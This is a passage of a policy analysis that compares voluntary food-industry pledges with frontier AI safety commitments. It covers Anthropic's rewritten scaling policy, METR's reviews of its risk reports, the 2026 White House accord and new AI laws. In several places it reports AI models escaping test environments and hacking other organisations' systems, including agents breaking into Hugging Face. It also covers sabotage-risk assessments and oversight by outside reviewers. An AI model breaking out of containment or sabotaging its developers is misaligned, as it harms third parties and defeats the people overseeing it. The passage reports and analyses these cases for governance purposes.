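Anthropic also found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests could not establish that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models also came out before such trials could finish. British bread makers did not have this difficulty, because a laboratory could measure whether a loaf contained more than 1.01 g of salt.

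Some of the later safeguards may also have been impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have formally kept its promise by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always meet them. It says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the policy's intent, which deserves some credit. South Africa's government relaxed its salt limits for cured meat but kept the law, so anyone who checked only compliance would have missed the change. Anthropic's retreat is easy to see because it published both versions of its policy.

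### Broken or rewritten

Anthropic would have broken its 2023 policy if it had reached one of the higher thresholds without the required safeguards and continued training. Instead, it changed the policy first, and it had said from the beginning that the policy would change.

Critics do not think this makes much difference. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely regard the rewrite as a broken commitment, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. In November 2026, more than 1,000 people signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, the research and advocacy group that organised it, cited the February decision and accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. The signatories ranged from safety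 researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably did not all have the same objection.

The critics are right that the old promise to pause was weak. Such a promise matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and a company that can withdraw it just beforehand has in effect promised only to give notice, though notice is still useful. Anthropic's board must approve each change, and the company publishes the new text, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. By contrast, when the British health department removed the requirements from its calorie pledge, researchers found out only through freedom of information requests.

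The rewrite is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's Seoul promise, which made no exception for careless competitors and which the company still listed on its website in July 2026. If one of Anthropic's models exceeded a threshold while a rival continued with weaker safeguards, Anthropic could keep the promise only by stopping or by changing what it counts as intolerable.

Other companies had already loosened their promises. In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI added a clause to its framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly. In early 2025, Google removed a 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford says Google justified this by citing competition and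 a complicated geopolitical situation, and he points out that companies face few immediate consequences for withdrawing such promises. All three companies cited or provided for pressure from competitors, though this doesn't prove that one company's retreat caused another's.

### Commitments that Anthropic kept

The best example of a kept commitment is ASL-3, a set of safeguards that Anthropic activated in May 2025. Anthropic's safety policy required them for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The company built filters that check users' requests and the model's answers, and block dangerous material. It says the policy drove this work. That is a self-report, but it is more convincing than most company claims under the Responsibility Deal because the policy described the safeguards before they existed.

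In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its bioweapon filters that had lasted 11 months before anyone at the company noticed. The Next Web covered it in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap looks more like a broken promise than the February rewrite does, even though it was an accident and attracted less criticism. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering it if Anthropic had kept quiet.

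Anthropic has also kept several promises to publish. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a report on the risk of sabotage (an AI model secretly undermining the people it works for) for every clearly more capable model. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The new policy requires a general risk report every three to six months, and the second came out in August, just under six months after the first. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to the rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of these reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had disclosed a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming.

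Anthropic's February policy introduced a "roadmap" of public safety goals that the company grades itself on but does not treat as firm commitments. By 2 April, it had achieved two of them. One was to launch a set of ambitious security research projects. Anthropic met this goal in five weeks because it only required the projects to begin, then replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects.

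Anthropic was able to keep these promises while continuing to release models, and it describes the cost of the ASL-3 safeguards as reasonable. No one has yet seen it keep a promise that required it to stop releasing models.

### What METR checked

METR, a California nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025 and has sometimes disagreed with them, so the company's own account is no longer the only evidence.

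For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the full and redacted versions of the report, asked for more evidence, and agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low. In March 2026, METR (2026) found that the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 mostly presented its evidence clearly. Two months later, METR (2026) rejected part of Anthropic's February risk report, which had relied partly on a staff survey to argue that the risk from automated AI research was low. METR thought the survey's small sample and question wording made it nearly useless for that purpose.

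METR's most detailed check, which began on 12 August 2026 and lasted 11 weeks, examined how much AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. Its staff saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staff numbers, and the dates when new models became available to most employees. Those dates are useful because a model may be helping to build its successor months before the public hears of it.

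Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore had to rely on the company's measurements of those models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and tell readers where a redaction mattered, but it could not reveal what Anthropic had removed. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check.

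The reason is plausible but also convenient, because the commercially valuable evidence about the speed of AI research is the same evidence outsiders need to judge the risk. Companies' secrecy about security similarly made it harder to score the White House commitments. In this case, though, someone independent has read the evidence.

### The disputed factor of two

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Its main calculation from test scores gave 1.9 times, but other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

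In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was a speedup factor just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall factor might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from one of the private figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

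Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is a doubling of the rate of progress. Drinks companies aimed for 4.9 g of sugar because the tax began at 5 g, and an AI company has a similar reason to prefer an estimate of 1.97 to one of 2. But while the drinks companies had to remove sugar, an AI company can end up below its threshold by choosing among uncertain estimates. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this deliberately, but its public wording was firmer than its private analysis, and readers learned this only in November, nearly three months later.

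In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low. METR also finds it plausible that the models had already crossed what it calls the company's early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the models seemed to have crossed it.

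METR's figures do not establish whether a safety threshold had been passed. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the recent acceleration, which would mean that AI alone had not quite doubled the pace of progress. It also compared recent progress with 2024 and 2025, while the February policy used 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. The company and its reviewers could reasonably reach different conclusions from the same data.

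### How independent the checking is

Anthropic's control over METR's reviews varied. In the November assessment, METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and Anthropic controlled only the redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based a lighter October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, Anthropic could edit the summary, which METR then approved.

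METR has published unwelcome findings under these terms, which is good evidence that it doesn't just approve what it receives. But it reviews companies by invitation, so a company that disliked its conclusions could refuse the next review unless its own policy required one. Food companies could not have stopped the evaluation of the American calorie pledge by withdrawing access, because the researchers bought their data from a market research company.

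Similar checks are possible at other companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes. Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, as well as Anthropic. Apart from any exceptions the report noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Companies seem more willing to let outsiders publish evidence about how their models misbehave than about how fast those models are improving.

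Anthropic's February policy requires an outside review if a risk report covers a highly capable model and the company has redacted so much that readers can't judge the report's conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board or the trustees decide whether a report meets that description. Since April, the trustees, a separate oversight body, have also been able to request a review.

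On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. The 2023 policy would have required a pause if a model crossed a threshold before its safeguards were ready. The February 2026 policy requires Anthropic to delay a highly capable model only if the company is clearly ahead of its competitors or if all of them have made a strong case that their own models are safe.

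## The September 2026 White House commitment and the laws around it

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed new voluntary safety promises at the White House. Each company agreed to set up internal controls, work with an outside auditor and have a board committee read the results, but it faces no penalty if it does none of this.

When companies signed the first White House commitments in 2023, no law dealt specifically with frontier AI. By September 2026, California had such a law in force, New York had passed one, and the European Commission could fine AI companies a share of their worldwide revenue. Laws now require much of what companies once promised voluntarily, so the new agreement matters most where it includes something the laws don't require, such as an outside audit.

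### What the six companies signed

News reports give the document two titles, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Trump signed it with Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Some reports list SpaceX instead of xAI because xAI is now part of SpaceX. All of these companies except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments.

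The text asks each company for four layers of controls:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including on hacking, biological and chemical threats, and that keep the models from breaking into other systems;
2. an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
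4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems are fixed.

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The wording about breaking into other systems came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed security incidents in which their models got out of test environments, in some cases into other organisations' computers.

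The promise to fix problems goes further than the 2023 commitments did. But the four layers set no maximum level of risk and do not require a company to hold back a model until it has fixed a problem. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Under a salt agreement on these terms, every bakery would have a laboratory, an outside inspector and a board committee, but the agreement would not limit how much salt it could use.

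### Who wrote it and how much was new

Zuckerberg came up with the agreement and circulated the draft, according to Semafor and Politico reports summarised in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). He discussed the idea with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Huang and government officials then helped shape the text. Food companies influenced the Responsibility Deal's pledges through committees and consultations, but one of the companies making the AI promises seems to have written the first draft.

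Microsoft's leaders and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text, but neither company signed it. Both had signed the 2023 commitments and published safety frameworks, so their decision not to sign doesn't show that they do less about safety than the six companies that did.

It is also unclear how much the six companies will do differently. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. OpenAI's board has had a safety committee since 2024, and Anthropic already lets METR review some of its risk reports. As with the Responsibility Deal, the companies could truthfully list existing work as progress. The outside audit is the part of the agreement most likely to lead to new action, especially at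 companies that have so far let outsiders see little.

### The first deadlines

The agreement originally had no dates. On 3 December, the White House published some, after a meeting between the companies and its AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
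| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Announce a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have an independent board committee meet and check compliance |

These dates improve on the 2023 commitments because anyone will be able to ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But a company can meet most of the deadlines just by starting something, as Anthropic did when it met its earlier goal of launching security research projects. The auditor has no deadline for finishing an assessment. The company must also hire the auditor a month before its own minimum standards are due, so the auditor may at first have little to audit against.

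The promises are voluntary. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls the deadlines binding, but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one.

### Praise and criticism

One of the warmer responses to the agreement came from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the agreement a positive step in many ways and a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the agreement was meant to balance regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety.

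There is also a practical case for the commitment. Congress had been stuck for years, so the likely alternative in September was no federal action. If the companies do hire auditors, Congress can draw on that experience when it decides what to require, as Argentina's Congress did when it turned voluntary salt agreements into law.

Critics mostly object that companies can ignore the commitment. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The congressman Ro Khanna welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency rather than to company leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, replied that existing security laws would punish negligent companies. Safety advocates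 answered that those laws apply only after the damage is done.

Khanna's point seems the most important. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, and those audits are still useful, but the law sets out what the auditors must check and punishes those who approve false accounts. The AI agreement has nothing similar. An AI company could choose a lenient auditor, agree on a narrow set of questions and share the answers only with its board.

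Even a demanding auditor would need support, as Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argued two weeks before the signing (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). She said that outside testers can find flaws but can't change what companies do without standards to measure against, ways to tell others about a failed test, and a duty to fix what the testers find. The agreement covers that duty only as a promise.

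Trump called the agreement "morally binding". When asked who would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that can act against a company for breaking a public promise.

The threat of a law was also weak. The agreement says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, but Trump promised on the day he signed it that he would never stifle the technology, and he rejected calls for "guardrails". His position was closer to Lansley's in 2011 than to that of the ministers who had threatened food companies with a law. By early November, Trump had softened a little and told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far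 behind China, according to Reuters.

### Other promises made in 2026

The September agreement was one of several. In May, the government agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models, and said its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing in updated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Government testers may be more independent than an auditor hired by a company, because they don't depend on the company for their fees.

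In August, the White House met AI companies to review a voluntary framework for vetting frontier models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, and that only the companies invited to take part would know the details. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes the meeting as an attempt to end confusion about how the government would regulate these models. It may make sense to keep some tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them. But if the whole framework is secret, the public can't tell whether a company has followed it or whether the government has relaxed it.

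In early December, companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed Britain's Dumfries House Principles. The principles came out of a meeting that King Charles held in Scotland two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that holds conferences on British and American affairs, drafted them. The ten principles include building AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design", keeping humans in control and protecting the environment. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether they are binding.

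Almost any AI company could say that it already follows principles this general. They resemble the five core commitments that every member of the Responsibility Deal signed, which gave evaluators little to assess. The principles may still have some diplomatic value. Microsoft signed them after staying out of the White House agreement, and the negotiations got competitors to discuss safety while the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was calling for international cooperation.

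### What companies must now do by law

Three laws turn parts of the earlier promises into duties.

| Law | Voluntary practice it makes compulsory | Who checks | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publishing a safety framework, following it, and reporting on new models | The state attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same | A new office in the state's financial regulator, with the attorney general bringing cases | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
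| The EU's AI Act, enforceable for these models since August 2026 | Testing the most capable models, reducing their risks and protecting them from theft | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 mainly covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models. It makes the Seoul promise to publish a framework legally binding and prohibits companies from ignoring their own frameworks. Companies must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days, compared with 72 hours in New York.

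California's SB 53 still lets each company decide what its framework says. A company can change thresholds it finds inconvenient if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have stopped a company from rewriting a promise to pause, as Anthropic did. South Africa's salt law was stricter in this respect, because only the government could set or loosen the limits.

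California's SB 53 requires companies to describe how they use outside evaluators but does not require an outside audit. In September 2026, California became the first state to pass a law on standards for AI audits, according to The News International. The White House agreement calls for an auditor but does not define a good audit, so a state law could supply the standard.

The European law is the strongest of the three because the Commission can check companies' claims itself. The Next Web reported in August that the Commission can now evaluate models and restrict their sale. It can also demand documents that a company would not publish. This matters most for the protection of model weights, about which companies had disclosed very little.

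European law also allows much larger fines than California's. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion in Europe and $1 million per violation in California. Many South African companies cut salt even though the fines were small. But California's fine would matter so little to a large AI company that, if it expected to gain a lot from an early release, it would have little financial reason to wait.

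### Early accusations and investigations

In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law. The group claimed that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

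The campaign group's accusation is unproven, but it shows a weakness in a law that holds a company to whatever framework it has written. A vague framework is harder to break than a precise one, so a developer that takes legal advice could respond by making its next framework vaguer.

Private lawsuits are another way to enforce safety. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action in San Francisco because its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The plaintiffs are suing under a California law against computer fraud, and argue that OpenAI can't escape responsibility by saying the agents acted on their own. If a court agrees, companies will have a reason to contain their models whether or not they have promised to.

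According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models.

The companies may have a defence. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption puts this kind of testing beyond the Commission's reach. If they are right, the law would cover a model once it is on sale but not while its developer is first finding out what it can do. The dispute suggests that AI is much harder to regulate than bread, because a model can do harm before it is released.

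The investigations could also make companies less willing to admit mistakes, since Anthropic and OpenAI are in trouble partly because they disclosed what happened. That is a good argument for compulsory incident reports, because a company that has to report an incident gains less by keeping quiet.

### The argument over a federal law

The United States still has no federal law on frontier AI safety. Much of the argument is about pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Duball writes that Congress is deadlocked and that Trump still opposed federal legislation when he signed the September agreement.

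Companies reasonably object to following different rules in different states, but a federal law could replace a strong state law with a weak one. In June 2026, a frontier developer proposed a compromise that it called "reverse federalism", according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Congress would write state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act into federal law, then stop the states from regulating the subject themselves. The proposal would also strengthen the government's centre for testing AI models. Companies would keep their existing duties, but states could no longer add to them if the technology became more dangerous. A bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, appeared at about the same time.

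OpenAI has also backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Rubio-Licht notes that Amodei had asked for the same thing, with evaluators given access similar to an employee's. Such a requirement would be much closer to independent verification than hiring an auditor under the White House agreement, if someone other than the company chose the evaluators.

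Anthropic's own bill was less demanding in some ways. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that evaluators would not have needed a licence under the draft, and that the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

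In November, Amodei published a tougher proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause.

Axios reported that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic was trying to shape the rules for its own benefit. The charge is plausible, because Anthropic already does some of this work, so the duties would cost it less than they would cost a smaller competitor. Britain's food manufacturers similarly asked for compulsory reporting of figures they already had. The leaked draft also gives critics some reason for suspicion, because it would make it hard for the government to block a model, and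 a company that wanted strict rules would not obviously start there.

The charge fits the November proposal less well. A compulsory wait would most hurt the company with the strongest model, and Anthropic was at or near the front. A government power to block training could also stop Anthropic's own work. Anthropic may still expect to gain from these rules overall, perhaps because they would slow its competitors too, but companies usually ask for laws they expect to gain from, and that does not make the laws bad. The better test is whether the final text would make Anthropic do something burdensome that it does not already do.

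Democrats won control of the next Congress in November, which makes a federal law more plausible, though Trump could still veto it. LaCasse reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Bill Gates have published proposals in time for the new session. Gates wants a separate AI regulator to enforce rules on major developers. The new Congress meets in January 2027, when New York's law takes effect and the six companies' board committees are supposed to aim for their first meetings.

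## Which features of an agreement went with compliance

Two of the food agreements with the best results, the early British salt targets and the sugar target for milk-based drinks, had a number, a deadline and a believable threat of a law or tax. Several agreements that failed also had a numerical target and a deadline, and some had better monitoring. The threat therefore looks important, and economists have a simple theory of why it would be. But there are too few cases to prove it, and companies sometimes made large cuts without such a threat.

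The table compares the main voluntary agreements. It leaves out taxes and legal limits because companies could not refuse them. The one new entry is Australia's Food and Health Dialogue, a partnership on salt that the government, food companies and health groups began in 2009.

| Agreement | Who set the target | Number and date | Who measured | Results by company | Coverage | Credible mandate | Outcome |
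|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British salt, 2003–2010 | Food Standards Agency | Yes | Agency (intake), companies (foods) | No | Manufacturers, shops and caterers | Yes | Salt in groceries down 5%, 2005–2011 |
| British salt, 2011–2017 | Health department | Yes | Companies, then Public Health England | Not until 2020 | Some large companies stayed out | No | 52% of average targets met in shops, intake flat |
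| English calorie pledge | Department and companies | Not for each company | Companies | Patchy | Many restaurant chains stayed out | No | Reports too poor to tell |
| English trans fat pledge | Department and companies | Yes | Companies | Yes | Mostly companies that had already acted | No | Negligible |
| British sugar in food | Public Health England | Yes | Government, from sales data | Only with permission | Shops and restaurants | Weak | Down 3.5%, target 20% |
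| British milk-based drinks | Public Health England | Yes | Government, from sales data | Only with permission | Whole category | Yes, a tax | Down 29.7%, target 20% |
| German soft drinks | Industry | Yes | Outside researchers | National average only | Whole industry | Weak | Down 2% by 2021, target 15% by 2025 |
| Australian salt | Government, companies and health groups | Yes | Companies, outside researchers | Little detail | About 42 companies | No | Some cuts, no target fully met |
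| American calorie pledge | Companies | Yes | Outside researchers | Combined total only | A third of packaged calories | None evident | Target beaten, probably without the pledge's help |
| White House AI, 2023 | Government and companies | No | Nobody assigned, later researchers | Yes, by researchers | 16 companies | Promised, then dropped | Public evidence for about half |
| Seoul AI, 2024 | Each company set its own risk limits | Date for publishing only | Nobody assigned, later researchers | Yes, by researchers | 16 companies | Varied by country | At least 8 published on time |
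| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 | Anthropic | Thresholds, no date | Anthropic, later METR in part | Yes | One company | Hoped for, then unlikely | Withdrawn in 2026 |
| White House AI, 2026 | Mostly the companies | Dates for first steps | Auditors the companies hire | Not promised | Six companies | Weak | Too early to tell |

### What the better agreements had in common

A numerical target and a deadline were clearly not enough to ensure compliance, since the German, American and British sugar agreements had both and still fell short. They did make it possible to check the results, which nobody could do for the English calorie pledge because a company could meet it by describing almost anything.

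Companies that set their own targets tended to choose easy ones. The American companies chose a total that they would probably have reached anyway because their sales were falling. An interviewee in *A critical interrogation of the legitimacy of commercial actors in food policy* described one of the world's largest food retailers announcing targets for salt, sugar and fat that it had already met. Independent targets prevent companies from choosing easy goals, but they don't ensure compliance. Public Health England set a demanding sugar target, and companies missed it by a wide margin.

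The threat of a mandate better distinguishes the agreements companies kept from those they didn't. Public Health England set the same 20% sugar target for food and for milk-based drinks, but only the drinks makers expected a tax if they did badly, and only they beat the target. But drinks are also easier to reformulate than biscuits, so the threat may explain only part of the difference.

Companies have also made some cuts without a serious threat. British cereal and yogurt makers cut sugar by around 14% without one, and the Dutch soft drinks industry reports large cuts without a tax like Britain's. In Australia, the government had threatened nothing, but *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”* (Magnusson and Reeve, 2015) reports that the average sodium in breakfast cereals fell by 25% between 2010 and 2013. Some of that might have happened without the agreement.

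The table can suggest which features to take seriously, but it can't isolate the effect of any one of them. It has only 13 agreements, while six features that can each be present or absent have 64 possible combinations. Britain also changed at least four things about its salt programme at about the same time in 2011, which makes their effects hard to separate. Finally, knowing that companies complied can influence whether a threat is judged credible.

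*The regulatory governance conditions that lead to food policies achieving improvements* (Ngqangashe, Friel and Schram, 2022) compares 29 food policies from 13 countries, including laws, taxes and voluntary schemes. It scores each policy from 0 to 1 on five features and looks for combinations that went with better food, diets or health. Thorough monitoring came closest to being essential, since 94% of the successful policies had it. Policies that combined monitoring, good design and limited industry involvement usually succeeded, even without strict rules or enforcement.

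That is encouraging for voluntary agreements, but the monitoring result is partly circular, because researchers can rarely show that a policy worked if nobody monitored it. The team also counted any improvement after a policy began, whatever its cause. The abstract must also misdescribe some of its figures. It reports that 96% of successful policies had all five favourable features but only 82% had the three, which is impossible, since any policy with all five also has the three. The figures probably measure how reliably policies with each combination succeeded.

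### Why a threat can produce voluntary action

Economists have studied the threat of a mandate mainly in the context of pollution. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, developed a widely cited model. In its simplest form, a company that refuses an agreement faces a probability *p* of a mandate that would cost it *C*. Refusing therefore costs the company *p* × *C* on average, and it will accept an agreement that costs up to that amount:

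most the company will accept = *p* × *C*

If the mandate would cost 100 and has a 0.5 chance of passing, the company will accept a voluntary cost of up to 50. If the chance falls to 0.1, it will accept only 10, even though its values and the cost of the mandate haven't changed. A new government could therefore end most of the voluntary effort just by sounding less interested in regulation.

Companies that spend only part of what a mandate would cost may still make a larger share of the cut it would require, because the first cuts are usually the cheapest. If the cost rises with the square of the cut, half the spending achieves 71% of the cut, and a tenth achieves 32%. This helps explain why a government might prefer an agreement to a fight over a law, since a certain 71% may be better than an even chance of the full cut or none.

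The formula gives the most a company will accept, but the company may do less. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, point out that the regulator also has a minimum, below which it would rather try for a law. The two sides can settle anywhere in between, depending on who bargains better. A government that lets companies draft the agreement will probably end up near its minimum.

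The simple version also depends on four assumptions, any of which can be false: that the company knows the probability, cares only about average costs, gains nothing else by acting, and escapes the mandate if it signs.

Segerson (1998), in *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches to Food Safety*, added the gains a company may get from a safer product, such as higher sales and fewer damages to pay. If those gains are *G*, a simplified version of the condition is:

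most the company will accept = *p* × *C* + (1 − *p*) × *G*

With gains of 20 and the other numbers unchanged, the company will accept up to 60 when the chance of a mandate is 0.5, and up to 28 when it is 0.1. Customers can therefore keep some voluntary action going after the threat of a mandate has faded, but they reward safety only if they can recognise it. Segerson concluded that the market works badly for foods whose dangers people can't detect even after eating them many times, unless companies expect to pay in full for the harm.

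Segerson assumed that a company could avoid the mandate only by meeting the same standard voluntarily. In practice, companies try to prevent a strict law by making a weaker promise. They may also sign and still face the law, as makers of milk-based drinks did when Britain decided to tax them. The value of signing therefore depends on how much it reduces the chance of a law. Suppose complying with the law would cost a company 100, and the voluntary work would not count towards compliance. If signing lowers the chance of the law only from 0.5 to 0.4, the company should accept a cost of about 10, rather than the 50 it could accept if signing ruled out the law.

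Companies can also lower the chance of a mandate by lobbying against it or by acting early on their own. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, a regulator has to work to get a law passed, and has less reason to do so once a company has made some improvement. Suppose a company spends 5 on early action and the chance of a law drops from 0.5 to 0.3. The most it would then agree to spend in total, including that 5, falls from 50 to 33.5. A small early improvement could therefore save the company money and leave the public with less benefit.

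This result depends on how the regulator can influence the law. If the regulator can affect how strict the law is but not whether it passes, early action does no harm in the model. Early action may also help in ways the model leaves out, such as by showing legislators that a safeguard is affordable.

The theory fits the difference between milk-based drinks and other British foods. It is harder to test on British salt, because nobody measured how likely companies thought a law was, and salt intake may have stopped falling before ministers dropped the threat. For AI, the theory suggests the 2023 White House commitments became less valuable to the companies once a federal law looked unlikely. But state and European laws became more likely during the same period, so the total threat may not have fallen much.

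Threats may also damage trust. *Comparative institutional analysis for public health* (Bekker, Mays and colleagues, 2018) compared the Responsibility Deal with All About Health, a Dutch programme of voluntary pledges. Neither programme punished anyone for staying out or breaking a pledge. English participants still tended to see the pledges as government control and acted cautiously, while Dutch participants wrote their own pledges and gradually made them part of their work. The Dutch government extended its programme to 2021, after the English one had wound down. But the paper did not compare the programmes' effects on health, and the Dutch programme attracted few large businesses. Trust may be easier to build with a local sports club than with a multinational whose profits depend on the product.

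### Free riding

A threat to legislate against a whole industry also allows free riding. If enough companies act to prevent the law, the others escape it too, without spending anything.

*Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) gives an example of two identical companies, each of which emits 10 units of pollution and makes a $100 profit. The regulator wants to cut their combined emissions from 20 units to 16, and will tax both companies if they don't do it voluntarily. If both join the agreement, each cuts two units, but if only one joins, it has to cut all four. The table shows the first company's profit, then the second's.

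| | Second company joins | Second company stays out |
|---|---|---|
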